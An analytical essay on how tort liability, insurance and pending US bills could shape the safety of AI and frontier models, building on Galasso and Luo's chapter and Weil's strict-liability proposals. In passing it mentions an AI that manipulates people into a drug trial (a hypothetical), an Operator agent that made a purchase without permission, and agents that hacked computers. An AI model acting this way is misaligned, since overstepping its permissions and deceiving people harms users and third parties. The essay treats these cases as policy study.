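The rule works less well when customers differ in how dangerous they are. In a hypothetical example, a developer sells access to equal numbers of careful and careless firms. Each firm has assets of $1 million and could cause an accident costing $11 million, so the developer would have to cover the remaining $10 million. The yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 for a careful firm and 1 in 100 for a careless one.

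| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall per year | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Surcharge if the developer can tell them apart | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Surcharge if it cannot | $55,000 | $55,000 |

Each firm pays for its own risk only if the developer can tell the firms apart. Otherwise, careful firms pay more than five times what they should, and a careful firm that gains only $40,000 a year from using the model will stop buying it. Once all the careful firms have left, the surcharge has to rise to $100,000. For this reason, Hay and Spier found that when customers differ in this way, it may be better to hold only the customers liable.

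Galasso and Luo answer the case for supplier liability by pointing to the implant industry, where DuPont and other suppliers could not identify safe customers and stopped selling to all of them. One difference is that an AI developer can often see what its customers are doing. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can inspect requests, set conditions for risky uses and cut off a customer who breaks them. It could also charge a careless firm more, or require safeguards before granting access.

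Monitoring can show a developer that a clinic is asking about drug doses, but not whether a doctor checks the answers. It fails for open-weight models, which customers download and run on their own hardware. 葉 notes that this makes oversight harder and that users can remove the safety restrictions. A developer of open-weight models knows as little about its customers' conduct as DuPont did, and often earns nothing from them.

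The other difference is that DuPont gave up very little revenue by leaving the implant market. Selling access to models is a large part of an AI developer's business, so a general withdrawal would be far more expensive than higher prices or closer supervision. The developer might still refuse particular uses. Medical start-ups that brought in little money and a high risk of lawsuits could be left without a supplier, even while the developer kept serving everyone else.

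US law already gives component suppliers some protection. The chapter explains that a supplier is generally not liable unless the component itself is defective or the way it was built into the product caused the harm. In *Garcia*, the court nevertheless let a claim go ahead against Google as the alleged maker of a component, the language model behind the app.

Galasso and Luo ask when Congress should go further and exempt suppliers from liability, as it did for suppliers of implant materials in 1998. They point out that such an exemption can affect how companies organise themselves, because it covers only suppliers that are not closely involved in the finished product. It discourages suppliers from making that product themselves and may encourage designs with clearly separate parts. This could be harmful in AI, because a developer that would lose its exemption by helping a customer test or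 adapt a model has a reason not to help.

By contrast, the AI LEAD Act could make a deployer liable for everything owed by a developer that is insolvent or beyond the reach of US courts. A deployer could have the case against it dismissed if the developer was in court and able to pay, and if the deployer had not modified or misused the system. Otherwise, the deployer could try to recover the money from the developer, but it would get little if the developer was bankrupt.

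This rule would give deployers a reason to prefer developers with enough assets to pay damages. It would protect victims when the deployer is a bank or a hospital chain, but a small deployer may be no more able to pay than the developer. Large developers would benefit, since customers of a start-up or of a foreign developer beyond the reach of US courts would take on extra risk. The bill would limit the risk from foreign developers by requiring them to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits. It would also stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably.

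The Great American AI Act contains a different exemption. It would require large developers to hire licensed private auditors, who, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. As with the implant suppliers, the concern is that a company earning a small fee will not risk enormous damages. But an auditor's job, unlike DuPont's, is to tell safe companies from unsafe ones. Immunity removes one reason to do that job well, leaving the threat of losing the licence as the main incentive.

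### Federal rules and state law

The chapter considers a federal system like the FDA's for high-risk medical devices, in which an agency sets safety standards and approved products are exempt from some claims under state law. Companies would know what they have to do in advance, rather than having a court decide after an accident. The system would also replace state rules that differ from one another. In September 2017, fewer than half of the states explicitly allowed testing of driverless cars, and those that did imposed different conditions.

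Federal preemption offers more certainty but less flexibility. State regulators at the time disagreed about whether a car on public roads needed a steering wheel or brake pedal, and a federal agency that settled the question too early might have pushed research in the wrong direction. Galasso and Luo note that preemption gives much more clarity when a statute states it explicitly. A year after the Supreme Court protected makers of approved devices in *Riegel*, it decided in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that federal drug regulation did not displace a claim under Vermont tort law.

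Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and undergo audits. The draft sets the threshold for catastrophe at death or injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

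In return, the draft would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would not affect state rules on how people use AI, and product liability claims would survive, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. This differs from the bargain the chapter describes because an AI developer that met every requirement of the draft would gain no protection from such claims. The developer would have fewer state regulations to follow, but jury verdicts would be no easier to predict.

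The preemption would expire after three years, and the Commerce Department could update key definitions. Both features address the risk, discussed in the chapter, that rules become hard to change. But the expiry date reduces the certainty that preemption is meant to provide, since a company planning a product for the 2030s could not know which state laws would apply.

The boundary between development and use is also unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of a chatbot law. A state could probably still regulate how companies offer chatbots to the public, but a law that forced changes in training or testing before release might count as regulating development. Courts would have to decide case by case which laws regulate development.

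Critics objected mainly to the draft's limits on state legislation. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the draft turned a floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling". A group of House Democrats, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, also declined to support it. The draft was nevertheless much narrower than the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate had rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill developed from the draft, according to Obernolte's office.

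*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report on talks between Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Their draft bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws.

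A duty of care can adapt as technology improves, but companies learn exactly what it requires only when someone applies it to a case. With advance review of each model, companies would know sooner, but the agency might misjudge a system it does not yet understand. The draft would combine the two approaches. Because its text is unpublished, it is unclear whether injured people could sue over a breach, or whether the draft would override state tort claims along with other state laws. These questions matter more to the chapter's argument than anything else in the draft, because they determine whether developers' expected liability costs would rise or fall.

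The RISE Act, which the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, comes closest to granting immunity in return for compliance. It covers AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers, but not self-driving vehicles. A developer would be immune from civil claims over a tool's errors if it published technical documentation about the model and explained the tool's limits and known failures to the professionals who use it. The immunity would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. Lummis's office argued that outdated liability rules expose developers to unlimited legal risk even when a trained professional is using the tool.

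The professional would remain liable, whereas the chapter expects liability to shift towards producers. Developers could still profit from research into safer tools, since Galasso and Luo's study of malpractice reform suggests that doctors who fear lawsuits pay for technology that prevents mistakes. Doctors would have to be able to recognise a safer tool, which the required documents might help them do. But developers would have little reason to fix dangers that neither they nor their customers had noticed, and a patient whose doctor had behaved reasonably might have nobody to sue.

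### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, neither chamber of Congress appeared to have passed any of these measures.

| Proposal | Main effect on liability | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Immunity for developers of professional tools who disclose enough | Introduced in the Senate, June 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal product liability for AI; states may go further | Referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee, September 2025 |
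| Great American AI Act | Keeps product liability claims; preempts state laws on model development | Discussion draft, June 2026; followed by the FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees in July |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care for developers; overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents | Introduced in the Senate by 1 October 2026 |
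| CLAIM Act | Easier suits by third parties against developers | Draft released in October 2026 |

Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Durbin and Lummis did not seek re-election, so the RISE Act will need a new sponsor. Hawley remains in the Senate and could reintroduce the AI LEAD Act and his bill on agents.

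## Liability as a safety tool for frontier AI, and what the chapter missed

Some legal scholars and campaigners see liability as a way to improve the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer and its customers agree on a price that leaves out the danger to everyone else, so developers take more risk than they would if they bore the whole cost. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, has a detailed plan for using the law to make them bear it. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said the main advantage is that the government would not need to know how to make a model safe, because developers, who have most of the expertise, would have to work that out.

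### The case for strict liability

Under ordinary US negligence law, an injured person has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. After a car accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a court would similarly ask whether a developer had done the usual testing, not whether it should have released the model at all. A developer that had done this testing would probably owe nothing if someone bypassed the safeguards and used the model to run a huge scam.

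Weil would therefore apply strict liability to training and deploying advanced AI, as courts already do for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Either courts or state legislatures could adopt this rule. A developer would then have a reason to delay a model that no known precaution could make safe enough.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, wanted a similar rule for Europe. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, recommended adding strict liability for general-purpose AI to the proposed AI Liability Directive. She argued that judges cannot say how much care is enough when even experts struggle to explain a model's output. Developers and the companies that build on their models would be jointly liable, and contracts could not limit their liability.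 At the time, four out of five major developers capped damages in their terms at $200 or less, or at what the user had paid.

Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, went further and proposed strict liability for all AI, mainly because fault makes little sense when nobody could have foreseen what an AI agent would do. They answer the objection that lawsuits would overwhelm companies by arguing that Europe's strict product liability rules have led to few disputes and that companies would still have defences. But rules that people seldom use may do little to change what companies build. They also suggest a defence for risks that science could not have revealed, which would excuse many of the unforeseeable harms that led them to propose strict liability.

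The two European papers and Weil's summary of his plan, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, don't cite Galasso and Luo. All three share the chapter's premise that companies will develop safer products if causing harm costs them more.

### Harm too large to pay for

The chapter's model supports this premise only up to a point. A higher H, the expected liability cost of an injury, favours safer technology, but H cannot exceed what the firm can pay. In a hypothetical example not from the chapter, a new technology adds 0.30 to profit and 0.20 to the probability of an accident. An accident causes harm of 20, and the victims always sue and win, but the firm can pay only 1.

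- The firm's expected gain is 0.30 − 0.20 × 1 = 0.10.
- The gain net of the full harm is 0.30 − 0.20 × 20 = −3.70.

The firm goes ahead because it is judgment-proof for any damages above 1. It also has too little reason to make the technology safer. Cutting the probability of an accident by 0.05 would prevent expected harm of 1.00 but save the firm only 0.05. Reducing the harm from 20 to 10 would save it nothing.

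Weil's first remedy is compulsory insurance, which increases the amount available to victims. In the example, the firm would drop the project if it had to buy cover of more than 1.5 at a premium that matched the risk. In a February 2026 talk at Harvard, Weil said the required cover would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover a model would not be allowed to train or deploy it. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance alone creates moral hazard, meaning insured companies take less care because someone else pays. Premiums would have to depend on what each developer does about safety.

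Weil told AXRP that current insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. That would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use, although courts usually award somewhat less per death. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies could pay damages of about $20 billion, and suggests that insurers could cover most or all of that. The largest technology companies could pay it themselves, so compulsory insurance at this level would matter most for smaller developers.

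For larger harms, Weil relies on punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. When a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more, he would make the developer pay for the catastrophe it risked. His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it fails to recruit enough people honestly, manipulates them into taking part. Participants who suffered side effects could sue, and the deceit would be a warning about what a more capable system might do.

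In the interview, Weil used the example of a system whose deployment carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of human extinction. The expected toll is 100 deaths from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second. At $10 million per death, that comes to $81 billion, which courts would spread over the smaller cases arising from the same risk.

The method works only if there are enough of these smaller cases. Let D be the harm from a catastrophe, p its probability, M the most that a developer can pay in one case, and k the number of near misses expected for every catastrophe. The developer expects kp near misses, for which courts can collect at most kpM. The expected harm is pD, so punitive damages can cover it only if

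D ≤ kM.

If M is $10 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the method can cover harm of $10 trillion, or a million deaths. With ten near misses, it can cover only $100 billion. Covering extinction would take about 8 million near misses per catastrophe, even counting only people alive today. Weil assumes in his law review article that M could be as high as $1 trillion, but covering extinction would still take 80,000. The method also works only if the developer can pay every time, and one $10 billion judgment might bankrupt it. It therefore suits large accidents better than extinction. Weil accepts that it would work poorly if near misses were rare, and says that governments might then need to approve models before release, as the FDA does with drugs.

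Another problem is that developers might suppress the visible misbehaviour that leads to lawsuits without removing the underlying danger. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Juries would have to estimate that extent after hearing opposing experts. He thinks rough estimates would be good enough, as long as they were not consistently too high or too low.

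Current law does not allow any of this. Courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, the US Constitution limits their size relative to compensatory damages, and no precedent bases them on harm that did not happen. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route.

### Objections to relying on lawsuits

Even under strict liability, victims must prove what caused the harm. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that this is hard when developers, deployers and users all influence what a system does. He suggests that courts presume the developer liable if an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice, unless the developer can show otherwise. Weil expects that victims will be able to trace many AI harms to a particular system. That is plausible for a hacked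 computer but not for election interference, which he accepts tort law cannot reach.

Lawsuits are also slow, and AI may advance faster than courts can respond. Weil answers that a statute could set the rules in advance, so that developers would act on the expectation of liability before anyone sued. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability deals directly with the risks developers impose on others. He would also accept safety rules, as long as they did not displace tort claims.

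Ramakrishnan raises a more serious problem in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers, and society relies heavily on developers to find them. Galasso and Luo's study of medical device lawsuits makes this worry more credible, since lawyers in that industry advised caution about redesigning a product during a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government or neutral experts need to check developers' safety work before harm occurs.

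He also defends negligence as the main basis for lawsuits, partly because it takes more account of AI's benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. Weil argues that under strict liability, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and carry on if the benefits of AI exceed its risks. That holds only if they receive most of the benefits. A model that helps to find a new drug may benefit millions of patients who never pay its developer. A firm that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may drop worthwhile projects.

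Insurers might also refuse to cover advanced AI. Weil considers this part of the safeguard, because an uninsurable model may be too dangerous to release. But insurers may also refuse because they have no data, and small developers would have the most trouble finding cover.

### Immunity and no-fault compensation

Haykel compares lawsuits with two other ways of dealing with harm from AI agents. The first is immunity in return for safety measures, as in the RISE Act. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed letting the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify developers. Certified developers would gain a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The certifying organisations would need developers as clients, so they might compete by being lenient.

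Haykel also doubts that AI safety is mature enough to justify immunity. OpenAI had designed its Operator agent not to make purchases without permission, but in February 2025 the agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without asking him.

The second is a fund that pays victims regardless of fault. The US scheme for vaccine injuries, which the chapter mentions as an example of federal liability reform, has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. A fund for AI would compensate victims faster than lawsuits would, but contributions would be hard to set without data on past harm. Developers might also spend less on safety if a shared fund paid for their mistakes, and the safest companies might stay out of a voluntary scheme.

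Haykel favours combining the approaches. He suggests, among other things, protecting certified developers from claims by their customers but not from claims by third parties, which fits the chapter's reasoning about third parties. His comparison leaves out catastrophes.

### Insurance, large firms and recorded data

Galasso and Luo expected insurance for early AI to be undeveloped or unavailable, because insurers would have too little data on accidents. The market in 2026 was more mixed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies for cyber incidents, professional mistakes and general liability. Insurers may therefore be covering AI risks that they never priced.

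Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies, and some, including Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB, have introduced products for AI liability. The terms of the new policies are inconsistent. Trout and colleagues think cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030, which suggests it is now well below the $10 billion Weil mentions. Trout works for an AI insurer, which would benefit if the market grew.

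The chapter was right about the shortage of data, but AI also changes so fast that data soon go out of date. Trout and colleagues write that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. They suggest that insurers test systems directly instead of waiting for a record of losses.

The chapter did not discuss the danger of many claims arriving at once. Three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments, so a single defect could affect thousands of insured businesses. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such losses for now, which would leave deployers without cover for failures they can do little to prevent. For catastrophes, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by developers, special bonds and government support. Government support would help compensate victims, but developers would still not bear the full cost of the risk.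 For the same reason, Weil rejects a cap like the one on nuclear operators' liability.

Galasso and Luo also thought that plaintiffs might prefer to sue large, cash-rich firms, as they do in patent cases. Early lawsuits over generative AI named OpenAI and Meta, but also Character Technologies, a much smaller company. The mother who sued Character Technologies in *Garcia* also sued Google. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, he sued the airline and won. These cases suggest that people first sue the company whose product they used and add a richer one if they can. But they are a weak test of this idea, because the largest developers also have the most users.

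Galasso and Luo suggested that manufacturers might design machines to record data, because agreed facts help to settle disputes. Chatbots produce transcripts, which can show a court what a system wrote but not why. Access to other records is also a problem. In 2023, Fernandez found that the main developers' terms did not provide for sharing information with companies that built on their models, apart from voluntary reports of bugs and incidents. If Ramakrishnan is right, liability gives developers a reason to record less about the dangers they find. Galasso and Luo allowed for this, suggesting that governments might have to require recording where manufacturers had no incentive to do it. Insurers could also help by asking for a technical investigation before settling a major claim, as Trout and colleagues recommend.

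### Harms the chapter barely considered

Most of the machines in the chapter have a person in charge, but general-purpose agents often have nobody watching them. Haykel notes that many US cases over self-driving cars depended on the driver's failure to pay attention, an argument that is harder to make about a product meant to work unsupervised.

Developers may still blame users. In four states and the District of Columbia, injured people recover nothing if they are even 1 percent at fault. In 33 other states, the threshold is 50 or 51 percent. Someone who gave an AI agent access to a payment account could lose a claim under these rules. The owners of the computers that AI agents hacked in 2026 are in a stronger position because they never chose to use the agents, though a developer might argue that the owners' security was poor.

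The model also covers only personal injury. Hacking mostly causes financial loss, and chatbots can cause psychological harm. Ramakrishnan lists several lawsuits filed in 2025 against Character Technologies and OpenAI, and writes that legislators are mostly responding to harms such as suicides that chatbots allegedly induced. The model could include these harms, but H depends on whether courts award damages for them. If courts do not, a developer has little reason to prevent them beyond protecting its reputation. Ramakrishnan wants negligence law to cover emotional and economic injury when an AI model behaves much as a person committing a serious wrong would. He would let a jury decide such cases without further evidence of carelessness.

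The chapter also leaves out open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall after publishing them. Fernandez would make developers of these models liable even if they earned nothing, with at most a narrow exemption for academic researchers who kept the models secure. Weil thinks a developer could be liable for harm done by a modified version of its model, but not for helping competitors catch up and so pushing other companies to rush. A developer that gives its model away has little revenue to set against even a small H, so strict liability could end many open releases. That would reduce misuse, but people who use the models for free would lose them.

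Liability may also do little for research that helps the whole industry. Weil expects developers to spend too little on making AI systems follow human intentions, even if they have to pay for harm, because competitors can use the results for free. He suggests prizes and subsidies for this work. The chapter makes a similar point about safer designs that are easy to copy.

Galasso and Luo's own evidence that liability encourages safer technology consists mainly of patents on medical devices. Patent records would omit much AI safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, monitoring how people use it or postponing its release. To find out whether liability encourages this work, researchers would need to compare developers' safety spending, testing and release decisions before and after a change in the law. They would also need to check whether models had become less dangerous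 or developers had only become better at avoiding lawsuits.
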